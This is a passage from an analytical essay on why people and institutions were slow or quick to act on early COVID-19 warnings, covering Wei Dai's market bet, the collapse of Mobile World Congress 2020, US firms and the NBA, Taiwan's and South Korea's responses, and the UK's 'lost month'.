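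Barnett's account suggests some embarrassment. In the January post, Barnett conceded that forecasting a possible global disaster would "sound alarmist". Nearly two years later, Barnett recalled staying silent at first because hardly anyone on respectable forums was predicting anything big. Friends had argued that the others were quiet because they had no model of the epidemic, not because they had one that predicted safety. This is good evidence that fear of looking alarmist can delay a public warning, even from someone used to giving probabilities. It is weaker evidence about the forecasts themselves, since entering a number on a website exposes a person much less than writing a post.

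Commenters on the post offered each other bets, and the alarmed side did not always win. One reader estimated that the virus would kill about 1 person in 67. Another correctly thought this was at least ten times too high, and offered ten-to-one odds that fewer than about 11.6 million people would die within a year.

### Wei Dai's bet

The best-known private bet is Wei Dai's, described as it happened in LessWrong's *Open & Welcome Thread—February 2020* (2020). On 10 February, Dai bought put options on the S&P 500 with a strike price of 3,000, about a tenth below the index's level at the time, and an expiry date of 17 April. The options would pay out if the index was below 3,000 on that date and would otherwise expire worthless. Dai could also sell them early, and their price would rise if a fall started to look more likely. Dai staked about a tenth of a portfolio that had until then been entirely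 in index funds.

The index kept rising for another week, and at one point the options had lost 40 per cent of their value. Later they were up 125 per cent, then 700, and at their highest reported point 2,600. When they were up 700 per cent, and so worth eight times what they had cost, Dai reasoned that if the original price was fair, the chance of things getting that bad must have been less than one in eight at the time of purchase. By the same arithmetic, the peak of 2,600 per cent implies a chance of less than one in 27, or about 4 per cent. Dai called this, "at least for me", the final nail in the coffin of the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all public information.

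Many people bet against the market every month, and the winners are the ones who get talked about. Dai also listed several pieces of luck: options had been unusually cheap, Russia fell out with Saudi Arabia over oil production, and American health agencies mishandled testing. Dai had lived in China and had family roots in Wuhan, which probably made the news harder to ignore. Dai underestimated how fast the government and the Federal Reserve would respond, sold too little near the bottom, and lost most of the paper profit, but the final return was still about ten times the stake.

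Copying the trade would have been much harder. Dai first described it in the thread about two weeks after buying, when the options had already more than doubled in price and share prices were falling fast. A newcomer needed a brokerage account and permission to trade options, which took Dai a day to get, and then faced gaps of 10 per cent or more between buying and selling prices.

Selling shares was risky as well. Early Retirement Now's *Feeling scared already?* (2020), published on 4 March, described an investor who sells at the low on Friday, 28 February, buys back in after prices jump about 5 per cent on Monday, and sells again after Tuesday's fall. Prices then rose 4 per cent on Wednesday. Anyone who made these trades at closing prices and bought back in again that day would have ended up with about 8 per cent fewer shares, despite being right about the pandemic. To profit, a seller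 had to stay out through the rally and then judge when to return, and few people managed both. Econlib reports that Yudkowsky made some money by buying at the bottom on 23 March, and that by then he too had begun to doubt that markets handle unusual events efficiently.

### Were the markets wrong?

Investors arguably priced the danger about right. SARS, swine flu and Ebola had done little lasting damage to American shares. On the day Dai bought the options, Fortune (2020) reported modelling by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski and colleagues suggesting that about 500,000 people in Wuhan might catch the virus, compared with 16,902 counted cases. This was bad news for containment, but it also implied that each infection was much less deadly than the official figures suggested. Shares are also a claim on decades of profits, and the S&P 500 was back at a record by 18 August. An investor who expected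 prices to fall by 34 per cent if the virus spread, and who put the chance of it spreading at 10 per cent, should have marked shares down by only 3.4 per cent, roughly the size of the January dip.

But the dip had disappeared by 19 February, and option prices are harder to justify. A 10 per cent chance of a crash should make insurance against one expensive, even if it barely moves shares. Instead, the VIX closed that day at about 14, well below its long-run average of 20. Cheng's evidence from March points the same way, though Cheng leaves open whether traders misjudged the risk or reasonably expected a government rescue. Investors were probably too calm in mid-February, but not by enough to make a safe profit obvious. The superforecasters' 3 per cent was probably also too low on 20 February, though not obviously so, and it was harder to defend in March.

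Investors may also have taken cues from one another for reasons unrelated to embarrassment. Prices are public, and Metaculus shows its users the crowd's forecast. A worried person who sees a steady price can reasonably conclude that better-informed people have checked and found nothing. If enough traders reason this way, a steady price partly reflects trust in earlier steady prices. Even Dai, who had bet against the market, was confused by its rise in mid-February.

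However, the timing of the crash fits a response to new evidence better than a pure cascade. On Sunday, 23 February, Italy locked down towns near Milan with almost 50,000 inhabitants, and heavy selling began the next morning. Investors seem to have been waiting for proof that the virus could spread widely in a rich Western country. They still sold before LessWrong's most prominent warning. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* notes that the S&P 500 fell about 7.5 per cent in the eleven days to 25 February.

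Lack of social permission therefore explains little of the delay in markets, because disbelief and uncertainty are enough to explain it. It could have mattered more for people who had to act in front of customers and rivals, such as the organisers of a trade fair expecting 100,000 visitors.

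## Firms and event organisers, from Barcelona to the NBA

Mobile World Congress, the mobile-phone industry's largest trade fair, was due to open in Barcelona on 24 February 2020. According to Tech Monitor, 109,674 people from 198 countries had attended the year before. The GSMA, the association of mobile operators that organises the fair, told reporters on 29 January that it would go ahead. It cancelled the fair on 12 February, although Catalonia had no confirmed cases and Spanish, Catalan and WHO officials saw no need to cancel. Exhibitors forced the decision by pulling out before the authorities acted, but most of them pulled out together.

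### How the fair collapsed

On 4 February, the Chinese phone maker ZTE cancelled its press conference at Mobile World Congress but kept its stand. DailyDOOH's *LG Pulls Out of #MWC2020 Citing #coronavirus Concerns* (2020) quoted ZTE as wanting "to avoid making people uncomfortable". The next day, South Korea's LG became the first company to withdraw completely. According to Gulf News' *Coronavirus weighs on Mobile World Congress*, LG did not want to send hundreds of its staff abroad without need, and cited the advice of most health experts. The GSMA (2020) still described the impact on the event as minimal.

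The technology news site Verdict (2020) kept a running list of withdrawals. The list has 41 organisations that pulled out completely, 39 of them with a date.

| Date in February | Complete withdrawals | Among them | What had just become known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | LG | Several people had caught the virus at a business conference in Singapore |
| 7 | 2 | Ericsson, Nvidia | The EU's disease agency counted 29 cases in the EU and UK, and rated the risk there as low |
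| 8 | 1 | VIAVI | A traveller from Singapore had infected British holidaymakers in the French Alps |
| 10 | 12 | Amazon, Intel, Sony, NTT Docomo | Britain had four more cases linked to the same traveller |
| 11 | 14 | AT&T, Cisco, Facebook | Reported deaths had passed 1,000, nearly all in China |
| 12 | 9 | BT, Deutsche Telekom, Nokia, Vodafone | WHO still saw no evidence of community spread outside China |

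The infections in Singapore were the most relevant news of that week, since people from several countries had caught the virus at a conference and taken it home. *Coronavirus fears spread to European conferences* (Meyer, 2020) reported them alongside the withdrawals of LG and Ericsson. The man who infected the holidaymakers in the Alps had been at the same conference. The twelve organisations that withdrew on Monday, 10 February, therefore had both new evidence and the example of firms that had already withdrawn, and their statements don't show which mattered more. In the statements that Verdict collected, no company mentioned Singapore or the Alps.

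The last two days look more like a cascade. On 7 February, Cisco told Verdict that it expected to attend, "based on current official advice". It withdrew on 11 February, though that advice had not changed. WHO's European office had said on 7 February that it was not asking organisers to cancel large gatherings, and a WHO spokesman repeated this almost word for word on 12 February, as Rubio, Busvine and Rosemain (2020) reported. The French operator Orange is a cleaner example because it changed its mind within a day. According to TechCrunch's *A list of MWC coronavirus cancellations so far* (2020), on 11 February Orange still intended to take part. It pulled out on 12 February, as did several other large European operators. BT's statement that day was nearly identical to the one AT&T had issued the day before, apart from the company's name. BT clearly did not write its explanation from scratch,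 though the two companies may have used a common template.

Each departure also made the fair less useful to the companies that remained. TechCrunch pointed out that mobile operators are the main buyers there, so an equipment maker had less reason to attend once its customers had pulled out, whatever it thought of the virus. LG may have worried about looking alarmist when it withdrew on 5 February, but a week later little-known companies were announcing withdrawals to get publicity, as Ingham noted in *How the Coronavirus Killed Mobile World Congress*.

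The 41 companies on Verdict's list made up about 1.5 per cent of the more than 2,800 that had signed up to exhibit, but they included many of the largest. Capacity Media's *GSMA cancels Barcelona's Mobile World Congress* reports that some companies with executives on the GSMA's board had announced they were staying away before the GSMA cancelled. The withdrawal of this small share of exhibitors was enough to close the trade fair, whereas an epidemic would barely slow if the same share of households stayed at home.

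### What officials said about the risk

On 7 February, the Catalan health minister, Alba Vergés, said Catalonia was not a risk zone. The region had investigated four suspected cases and all had tested negative, according to the Government of Catalonia (2020). Antoni Trilla, an epidemiologist at Barcelona's Hospital Clínic, told Catalan News that people there should worry more about flu than about "a virus we don't have among us".

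This was true but revealed little about the fair's risk, because any infected visitors would have come for the fair. Oriol Mitjà, a Catalan professor of infectious diseases, estimated that a single case would have a 20 to 30 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, and that three infected visitors would have a 50 per cent chance. (If each case has an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance for three is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent.) Yet even Mitjà called it "reasonable" to go ahead, as long as the organisers considered the risks and somebody clarified who would pay to control an epidemic.

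After the cancellation, the Spanish government insisted there had been no public health grounds for it. La Moncloa's *Government sympathises with those affected* (2020) noted that Spain had two confirmed cases, both contracted abroad. The Catalan president, Quim Torra, blamed an "epidemic of fear" in the media.

Catalonia confirmed its first case on 25 February, which would have been the second day of the fair. VilaWeb's *First case of coronavirus confirmed in Catalonia* (2020) reports that the patient was an Italian woman living in Barcelona who had visited the Bergamo and Milan area earlier that month. The GSMA had planned to bar travellers from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, to require anyone else who had been in China to prove they had left at least 14 days earlier, and to take visitors' temperatures. These checks would not have stopped someone returning from Milan without a fever.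 The companies were right to stay away, but partly by luck, since none of their published statements mentioned Italy.

Integrated Systems Europe, an audiovisual trade show in Amsterdam with more than 80,000 visitors, went ahead on 11 February. LG had pulled out of that too, citing WHO's advice to "promote social distancing". The show's managing director, Mike Blackman, replied that the advice was about meeting people who might be sick. By 7 February, only three companies from outside China had withdrawn. The Amsterdam and Barcelona organisers faced the same virus on the same continent in the same week, so the evidence about the disease can't by itself explain why only one fair went ahead. But Barcelona's fair was larger and was due to start almost two weeks later, which gave its exhibitors more time to watch one another.

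### Duty of care, contracts and insurance

Few of the companies that withdrew said they thought the danger was high. Ericsson (2020) wrote that it could not promise to keep its staff and visitors safe "even if the risk is low". CommScope, which makes network equipment, also called the likelihood of infection low, but said it would not risk its employees' health or a quarantine that would disrupt its business. Five companies on Verdict's list used the phrase "an abundance of caution".

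No employer can guarantee that nobody will catch flu at a trade fair, so Ericsson's standard, taken literally, would rule out all of them. It worked better as a justification for withdrawing than as a rule. Citing a duty to employees lets managers withdraw without forecasting a pandemic or admitting fear, which is the kind of excuse Katja Grace thought alarms can provide. But companies do have this duty, and CommScope's worry about quarantine was an ordinary business calculation, so these statements don't prove that embarrassment had been holding anyone back.

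Under the exhibitors' contracts, withdrawing cost less than it appears. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *GSMA offers some clarification on MWC cancellation fallout* (2020) quotes the terms, under which an exhibitor that pulled out less than 120 days before the fair owed the full price of its stand, and the GSMA could keep the fees if an epidemic stopped the event. By February, exhibitors could not count on getting that money back whatever they did, so the fee was no reason to attend. A company concerned only with money might still have waited for the GSMA to cancel, since, according to thinkSPAIN, those still planning to attend could seek compensation, while those that had withdrawn had to bear their own losses. Nine organisations on the list withdrew on the day the GSMA cancelled, though waiting a few more hours might have left them better off financially.

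The GSMA had a stronger financial reason to wait. Insurance experts told Reuters that any cover was unlikely to pay out unless the authorities restricted public gatherings. The Business Standard's *Spanish health authorities say no reason to cancel Mobile World Congress* describes behind-the-scenes pressure on Spanish officials to declare a public health risk, which they refused to do. Exhibitors' insurance was no more help. Insurance Business' *Mobile World Congress cancelled* quotes a policy that excluded losses from a disease that led to quarantine or travel warnings, and even losses from the fear of these, "whether actual or perceived". An insurance policy can act as a pre-agreed trigger, but this one depended on officials who had reasons not to declare a risk, including the roughly €492 million a year that the fair brought Barcelona.

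The GSMA changed its explanation for cancelling. In its statement of 12 February, it praised the "safe and healthy environment in Barcelona" and cited "global concern" about the outbreak, which comes close to saying that other people were afraid. Two days later, its marketing chief told Pressman (2020), in *'There will be MWC in Barcelona next year'*, that the decision was "absolutely health and safety" and had nothing to do with money. She said recent advice from the EU's disease agency about the risk of large events had played a part. That advice was new evidence of a kind, but the GSMA would probably have had to cancel without it because so many of its largest exhibitors had withdrawn.

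### Planning without an audience

A supermarket can prepare for an epidemic without announcing it. H-E-B, a chain based in San Antonio, Texas, had kept a pandemic plan since 2005, when bird flu was spreading in Asia, and had used and revised it during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Solomon and Forbes (2020) interviewed its managers for Texas Monthly in *Inside the Story of How H-E-B Planned for the Pandemic*. In an extract reprinted by Hot Air (*Inside the story of how H-E-B planned for the pandemic*, 2020), Justen Noakes, the head of emergency preparedness, said that the company began watching the virus in the second week of January, after reports from its suppliers in China. On 2 February, his team compared the plan with what was happening in China. The company also asked Chinese and later Italian retailers about their experience, and its managers rehearsed their response in tabletop exercises.

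Customers saw little of this until early March, when H-E-B began limiting how much of certain products each person could buy. The month between the private steps and the visible one fits the idea that fear of looking afraid delays visible precautions most. It may also reflect ordinary shopkeeping, since a grocer has no reason to ration goods while the shelves are full. As Grace's point about rules written in advance suggests, the written plan probably helped too, because Noakes could respond to a new virus by following a procedure agreed years earlier.

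However, Ananth Iyer, a professor of operations management at Purdue University, told Courthouse News that all large grocers prepare for the worst because they often have to recall contaminated food. If so, H-E-B's plan alone doesn't explain why it was better stocked than its rivals in March. Its early calls to China may have mattered more. The account also comes from the company's own managers, who gave it after customers had begun praising them. Even they had not foreseen the rush on toilet paper.

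In late February, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the San Francisco cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, publicly shared a plan for staff with four tiers, each for a different outcome of the outbreak. The third tier required people to work from home, according to The Block's *Coinbase announces plans for 'remote-first' work policy in light of COVID-19*. On 3 March, Coinbase (2020) said it was publishing its planning materials in case they helped other companies.

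A staged plan spares managers from deciding each day whether to risk looking alarmist. Publishing it also lets employees see when the company should act and shows rivals that they would not be acting alone. It is hard to tell whether any other company followed Coinbase's plan. H-E-B's plan could help keep its own shelves full, but because it was private, it could not give other companies social permission to act.

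Larger employers soon began advising staff to work from home. At the start of March, Twitter was "strongly encouraging" its employees worldwide to do so, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google and Twitter tell employees to work from home due to Coronavirus* (2020). Washington State announced a death from the virus on 29 February, and on 4 March health officials in King County, which includes Seattle, asked employers to let people work from home if they could. Microsoft and Amazon followed that day with the same advice to their Seattle-area staff.

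Twitter had no such official request to cite, but remote work was easier for it than for most companies. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, already favoured the idea, and Twitter described the new policy as an extension of an existing plan. Coinbase had also been considering more remote work before the pandemic. Unlike a restaurant or a car factory, these companies could switch to remote work easily and had a ready excuse for doing so, which can explain why they moved early.

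### The evening of 11 March

On the evening of 11 March, officials stopped a National Basketball Association (NBA) game between the Utah Jazz and the Oklahoma City Thunder just before it started. According to a timeline from TSN, a Canadian sports network, the actor Tom Hanks announced at 9.15 pm Toronto time that he and his wife, Rita Wilson, had the virus. At 9.27, news broke that the Jazz player Rudy Gobert had tested positive, and four minutes later the NBA suspended its season.

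BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that Gobert had recently deliberately touched every microphone at a media session to show that he thought people were overreacting. Once he tested positive, the NBA knew that both teams would have to quarantine and that the Toronto Raptors had played against him two nights earlier, so it hardly needed social permission to stop play.

Sports organisers who followed the NBA had weaker evidence. A college basketball game between St. John's and Creighton still started at Madison Square Garden in New York the next day, but the organisers cancelled the whole tournament at half-time. They had learned little about the virus since tip-off, but other leagues and tournaments were shutting down that day. Good Morning America puts the national count at about 1,267 cases and 38 deaths on the day of the NBA's decision. The White House issued social distancing guidelines five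 days later.

Researchers quickly measured the response to only one part of the evening, Hanks's announcement. Jessica Gall Myrick and Jessica Fitts Willoughby surveyed 682 people the next day. Penn State's *Tom Hanks' COVID-19 diagnosis likely shaped behaviors, thoughts toward virus* reports that just under 90 per cent had heard the news, and about half of those said it had changed how they thought or behaved. News that almost everyone hears within a day can create common knowledge, which a good newspaper article in early February could not. Someone who wanted to cancel a dinner on 12 March could assume that the other guests had heard the news too.

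It is much less certain that Hanks changed what people did. The survey had no comparable measurement from before the announcement, and people are poor judges of which news changed their behaviour. WHO had used the word "pandemic" earlier the same day, and President Trump announced a suspension of travel from Europe within about an hour of the news about Hanks and the NBA. Murrow College's *Celebrity illness disclosures affect people's health behavior* acknowledged that nobody had shown a direct link between Hanks's illness and Americans' searches for information about the virus.

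Search data suggest that the change had already begun. *People behavioral during health information searching in COVID-19 era*, a review of research on how people looked for health information, cites a study of Google searches by Mangono and colleagues. It found that searches for social distancing rose, and searches for nearby bars and restaurants fell, on 8 March, three days before WHO's announcement and before anyone outside a small circle knew that Hanks or Gobert was ill. HealthITAnalytics' *Cell Phone Data Shows Social Distancing Trends During COVID-19* reports that Americans began reducing their movements before local orders required it. The evening's events probably sped up the change, but daily figures cannot show how much of it was due to an actor, a basketball league or a president, who all made news within about an hour. Hourly data could separate the effect of WHO's announcement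 from that of the evening's events, and comparing basketball fans with other people might isolate some of the NBA's effect.

American companies and households made many of these changes before their national government asked them to, whereas in Taiwan and South Korea the government acted first.

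## Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwanese inspectors began checking passengers from Wuhan for fever on 31 December 2019, three weeks before Taiwan confirmed a case. South Korean officials called in the makers of diagnostic tests on 27 January 2020, when the country had four cases. Both governments had been through an earlier coronavirus outbreak, Taiwan with SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2003 and South Korea with MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) in 2015. The usual explanation for their speed is this experience, which could have made officials quicker to believe in the danger, left them with better laws and equipment, or removed the embarrassment of acting early.

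### Taiwan before its first case

Taiwan's response began with an anonymous post on PTT, a Taiwanese message board, at about 2 am on 31 December. According to Central News Agency's *How an online post forewarned Taiwan about COVID-19* (2020), Lo Yi-chun, deputy chief of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, saw it an hour later in a chat group for the agency's doctors. The post included a chest scan, a hospital test result and screenshots of messages from Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police reprimanded three days later. Lo said the word "SARS" was enough to get his attention. Within hours, the agency emailed WHO to ask for information, and inspectors started boarding direct flights from Wuhan before passengers could get off.

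Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) explains that officials strongly suspected the disease was spreading between people but could not confirm it, and designed the border checks as if it were. (The email to WHO mentioned that patients were in isolation but did not state outright that the disease was spreading between people, and WHO later denied that Taiwan had warned it of this.) The checks also required few resources. At one point in January, Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare counted 26 flights and 2,845 passengers and crew. On 22 January, Taiwan CDC listed an announcement that the checks had caught the island's first case.

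The government had already opened its Central Epidemic Command Center on 20 January and put the health minister in charge of coordinating the other ministries. Wang, Ng and Brook's *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (2020), an article in the medical journal JAMA, counts at least 124 actions over the next five weeks.

Many of Taiwan's measures concerned masks. On 24 January, it banned the export of surgical masks, though its factories were making 2.44 million a day and local demand was 1.3 million. A week later the government began requisitioning the factories' output, and sent soldiers to work on the production lines. From 6 February, each holder of a health insurance card could buy two masks a week at a fixed price. Lin, Wu and Wu (2020), in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*, put production at 13 million a day by early March.

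On 27 January, Taiwan's insurance and immigration agencies linked their records, which took one day. Doctors could then see from a patient's insurance card whether the patient had recently been in an affected area, even if the patient didn't mention it. Officials also retested 113 people for COVID-19 who had severe respiratory illness but had tested negative for flu, and found one case.

The figure of 124 is a better measure of how much Taiwan did than of how well it worked. The list that Wang and colleagues published includes extensions of earlier bans, an app showing which pharmacies had masks in stock, and police questioning over a rumour about toilet paper. Modellers had expected Taiwan to have the second-highest number of imported cases in the world, but it had 30 cases on 24 February. The list does not show which actions had kept the number down.

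### South Korea's tests

South Korea took its earliest steps out of public view. On 17 December 2019, two dozen specialists worked through an exercise in which a South Korean family caught pneumonia after a trip to China (Shin, *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*, Reuters). *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, reports that the exercise persuaded the agency that it needed a test for any coronavirus, including unfamiliar ones from animals. The agency was using such a test in January, and it detected the country's first case. By 24 January, all 18 regional public laboratories were running it.

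Public laboratories could not have coped with a large outbreak on their own. On 27 January, officials summoned representatives of more than 20 medical companies from their Lunar New Year holidays to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. The Japan Times (2020) reports that the officials asked the companies for test kits immediately and promised swift approval. "We believed that it could develop into a pandemic," recalled Lee Sang-won, an infectious disease expert at the agency who attended the meeting.

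*Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes how the agency published its own testing method on 29 January so that companies could copy it, then compared each company's kit with that method. Regulators approved the first kit on 4 February. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had trained their staff, passed a proficiency test and begun testing. Approving a kit this quickly risked lower quality, since a year of clinical trials would have produced a better one. To limit the risk, government laboratories checked the private laboratories' early results against their own.

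On 18 February, South Korea confirmed its 31st case, which led investigators to a large outbreak in Shincheonji, a secretive church in Daegu. Accounts differ on how many tests laboratories could run each day by then. The public network could run about 2,000. Park and colleagues suggest that capacity rose to 20,000 once private laboratories joined, but Kim and colleagues date that figure to 9 March, and *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management* reports that capacity passed 15,000 at some point in February. Without the private laboratories, the public ones would have needed four or five days to test the roughly 9,000 church members in Daegu, and could have tested nobody else in that time.

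About 40 per cent of the church members tested positive. Acting early had not kept the virus out, and South Korea briefly had the largest outbreak outside China. But officials could see where the virus was, and they brought new cases down from a peak of 909 a day to 87 on 18 March without a national lockdown.

### What the earlier outbreaks left behind

SARS killed 73 people in Taiwan by Lin and colleagues' count, but *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* reports 181 deaths among 668 likely cases. Central and local authorities had overlapping powers, and the lockdown of a Taipei hospital caused lasting controversy. In 2004, the government set up a national command centre for epidemics, and later amended its disease law to make clear who was in charge. It also put infrared thermometers in every airport, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model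 for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*.

South Korea had 186 cases of MERS and 38 deaths, and according to Devpolicy, more than 16,000 people went into quarantine. The disease agency had a new test, but the law did not allow anyone else to use it. Infected people spread the virus as they went from hospital to hospital, according to The Regulatory Review's *South Korea’s Success Against COVID-19* (2020). Officials also withheld information to avoid a panic, and Dyer (2021) writes that rumours spread in its place.

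Each failure led to a specific fix. Parliament allowed regulators to approve unlicensed tests in an emergency. It also let health officials see patients' phone locations and card payments without a warrant, and required the health minister to publish where patients had been. *Lessons for America* (Kim 2020) describes these powers in detail. The duty to publish is especially relevant to the fear of causing panic, because an official legally required to release bad news does not have to decide whether the public can bear it.

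Most of these repairs gave officials standing powers to use when they saw fit. Under Article 17 of Taiwan's *Communicable Disease Control Act*, the Ministry of Health and Welfare "may" open a command centre, with the cabinet's approval, in view of an epidemic at home or abroad. Including epidemics abroad meant the ministry didn't have to lose weeks waiting for a domestic case, but somebody still had to make the decision. On 21 February, Taiwan adopted a true pre-agreed trigger for schools. One case would suspend a class for 14 days, two would close the school, and once a third of the schools in a district had closed, the rest would close too. A head teacher who closed a school under that rule would not have to defend the decision to parents.

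Park and colleagues doubt that a fixed number of cases could be used to decide when to expand testing. Their agency brought in private laboratories after four cases of COVID-19, but kept mpox testing in government laboratories because it expected that disease to spread less widely. They recommend relying on expert judgement and expanding testing as soon as a crisis seems likely. Officials who do this could face the same doubts that slowed other governments, unless they have acted early on such a judgement before.

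South Korea first used its new approval procedure in 2016, after WHO declared an emergency over the Zika virus, and took about 60 days to get private laboratories testing. In 2020, it took 10 days to get them testing for COVID-19. The legal power was the same both times, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. By 2020, staff had a procedure to copy and companies knew what regulators wanted. Both tests also used the same laboratory technique.

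### Belief, powers or embarrassment

Belief best explains Taiwan's response on the first day. Lo saw the word "SARS", thought the messages were genuine and passed them on, and the government acted within hours. Lin and colleagues also attribute Taiwan's caution to its distrust of China and its exclusion from WHO, which had given it little help in 2003. Officials who expected Beijing to hide an outbreak, and did not expect WHO to find out, had little reason to be reassured in mid-January by "no clear evidence" of spread between people. Two experts Taiwan had sent to Wuhan reached the opposite conclusion at about the same time.

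It is harder to show that memory removed embarrassment. Lin and colleagues note that governments that act too early risk looking "paranoid" afterwards, so Taiwan faced this risk too. But Taiwan had made early action routine. It had opened command centres for swine flu in 2009 (Wikipedia, *Central Epidemic Command Center*), dengue fever in 2015 (Taiwan Today, *Dengue fever control measures upped in Taiwan*, 2015) and Zika in February 2016 (Taiwan Today, *Zika virus prevention measures upped in Taiwan*, 2016). The Zika centre closed about a year later without there having been an epidemic. For an official in January 2020, proposing another centre was much less awkward than proposing something new, because the government opened one every few years.

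In South Korea, officials seem to have come to fear looking slow more than looking alarmist. Critics had attacked the government for its slowness and secrecy during the 2015 MERS outbreak, and Lee Sang-won said of his agency, "We were hurt so much, and we felt remorseful." The public had changed as well. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* cites a 2020 poll in which South Koreans reported following health advice more closely than they had during MERS. However, remorse could also have made officials take the danger more seriously, and an interview Lee gave in March 2020, when the world was praising South Korea, is not enough to tell which motive mattered.

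Each government was quickest where it had failed in earlier outbreaks. This suggests that the main effect of those outbreaks was not to make officials bolder, since bolder officials should have been bold about everything. South Korea raced to produce tests but did not ban entry from China, though some experts quoted in *COVID-19 in South Korea* thought it should have. According to Kim, it added an explicit power to ban mask exports to its disease law only on 3 March, more than five weeks after Taiwan's ban. Taiwan guarded its airports but let passengers from the cruise ship Diamond Princess go ashore on 31 January, before anyone knew of the infections on board. Its laboratories could run only about 1,300 tests a day in mid-February.

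This pattern suggests that laws, equipment and practice largely shaped the responses after the first few days. The evidence is not conclusive, because South Korea also had trade and diplomatic reasons to keep its border with China open, and Taiwan had so few cases that it hardly needed more tests. Powers and permission also overlap, since Grace's argument implies that a written procedure can supply both. Internal messages from January 2020 would provide a better test. If South Korean or Taiwanese officials worried about seeming alarmist but went ahead because the law covered them, the messages might show it. If they never had that worry, the law would have mattered only because it gave them the power to act.

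### Other governments

China had more SARS cases and deaths than anywhere else, yet it still lost the first weeks of January. Li in Wuhan and Lo in Taipei both remembered SARS and drew the same conclusion from it, but only Lo could warn colleagues without risk. They held much the same belief but differed in their permission to act on it, though Li had to fear the police, not just ridicule.

Canada is a less extreme case. SARS killed more than 40 people there, most of them in and around Toronto, and the country set up a national public health agency in response in 2004. It still admitted most foreign travellers until the middle of March 2020. Canadian officials generally followed WHO, which advised against travel restrictions, whereas Taiwanese officials had learned to manage without WHO. Canada was also much further from Wuhan than Taiwan was and received far fewer visitors from China for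 its size, so waiting looked safer.

Mongolia had only nine probable cases of SARS in 2003 and no deaths. It nevertheless closed its schools and its road crossings with China in late January 2020 and cancelled public celebrations of the lunar new year in February. It confirmed its first case on 10 March. Mongolia has a long border with China and few intensive care beds, so its officials had good reason to think they could not cope with an outbreak. They also had practice, because local authorities sometimes quarantine towns when someone catches plague.

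A bad experience with SARS was therefore neither necessary for acting early nor enough to ensure it. Three countries are too few to support much more than that, especially since each exception is easy to explain afterwards by some local reason.

### Early deaths and the limits of the comparison

*How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19* (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports 7 deaths in Taiwan by 6 June 2020, or about 0.3 per million people. The world had recorded almost 400,000 deaths by then, or about 50 per million. South Korea had 305 deaths by that summer, or 6 per million, according to *S. Korea* (Your Local Epidemiologist). Differences in testing cannot account for such a large gap.

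The figures cover only the first wave. Most COVID-19 deaths in both countries came in 2022, when the more contagious Omicron variant spread widely. The early measures did not protect either country permanently, but they delayed widespread infection until most adults had been vaccinated and the virus was less dangerous to them.

The measures also intruded on privacy and liberty. Taiwan tracked quarantined people through their phones and fined one couple the equivalent of $10,000 for breaking quarantine. Lin and colleagues argue that officials had no legal basis for publishing the names of people who had travelled abroad unnecessarily, and that nobody had properly examined whether the law allowed officials to link so many databases. In South Korea, public reports on patients' movements included their cinema seats and visits to plastic surgery clinics. One governor seized Shincheonji's membership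 list, which included people who had hidden their faith from their families, and the church's leaders complained of a "witch hunt". A government that copied these powers to save time would have to accept some of the same harm or find a way to limit it in advance.

Geography also helped. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border, with North Korea, is closed, so officials in both places could screen nearly everyone who arrived. But the United Kingdom is also mostly an island, and it entered 2020 with its own detailed plan for an influenza pandemic.

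## The United Kingdom's February and March

Britain's pandemic plan reassured ministers more than it prepared them. In early 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, repeatedly told the Cabinet that the country was ready for a pandemic. On 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a lockdown that nobody in government had properly planned for.

The fullest official account of the weeks in between comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett. For its report on political decisions, 166 people gave evidence in person, according to *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, summed up the response of the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast as "too little, too late". She called February 2020 "a lost month", the phrase the Independent Panel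 had used for the whole world.

### From the first warnings to the lockdown

SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Three days later Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, emailed a few colleagues about it. Farrar quotes the email in *If anything happens to me, this is what you need to know*. In it he predicted a global pandemic of "uncertain severity" and added that outbreaks since 1918 had never turned out quite as bad as they first looked. He also worried that the government was underestimating the danger. On 3 January, however, he had told his chair that there was nothing for Wellcome to do, because a contact in Beijing had ruled out SARS.

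On 27 January Farrar joined a call with Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. They listed first steps towards vaccines, treatments and tests, none of which required the public to do anything. Wellcome's staff were already thinking about home working and school closures.

Before a WHO meeting on 11 February, Farrar sent colleagues his estimates that each infected person was passing the virus to between 2.5 and 3 others, that 200,000 to 300,000 people in Hubei had caught it, and that more than 10 per cent of China's confirmed cases were probably dying. That death rate was a poor guide to the risk for an average infected person. China had reported only a little over 1,000 deaths, about half a per cent of even his lower estimate of infections, though some patients would die later. Still, Farrar told his colleagues that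 the estimates came close to Britain's "reasonable worst case", the scenario officials use for planning.

Hallett found that all four governments knew that planning scenario involved up to 80 per cent of the population being infected and a very significant loss of life. In a country of about 67 million, that is more than 53 million infections and, at a fatality rate of 0.5 per cent, about 270,000 deaths. This does not prove that ministers were hiding their alarm, because a planning scenario isn't a forecast, and a minister could know the figure and still expect something much milder.

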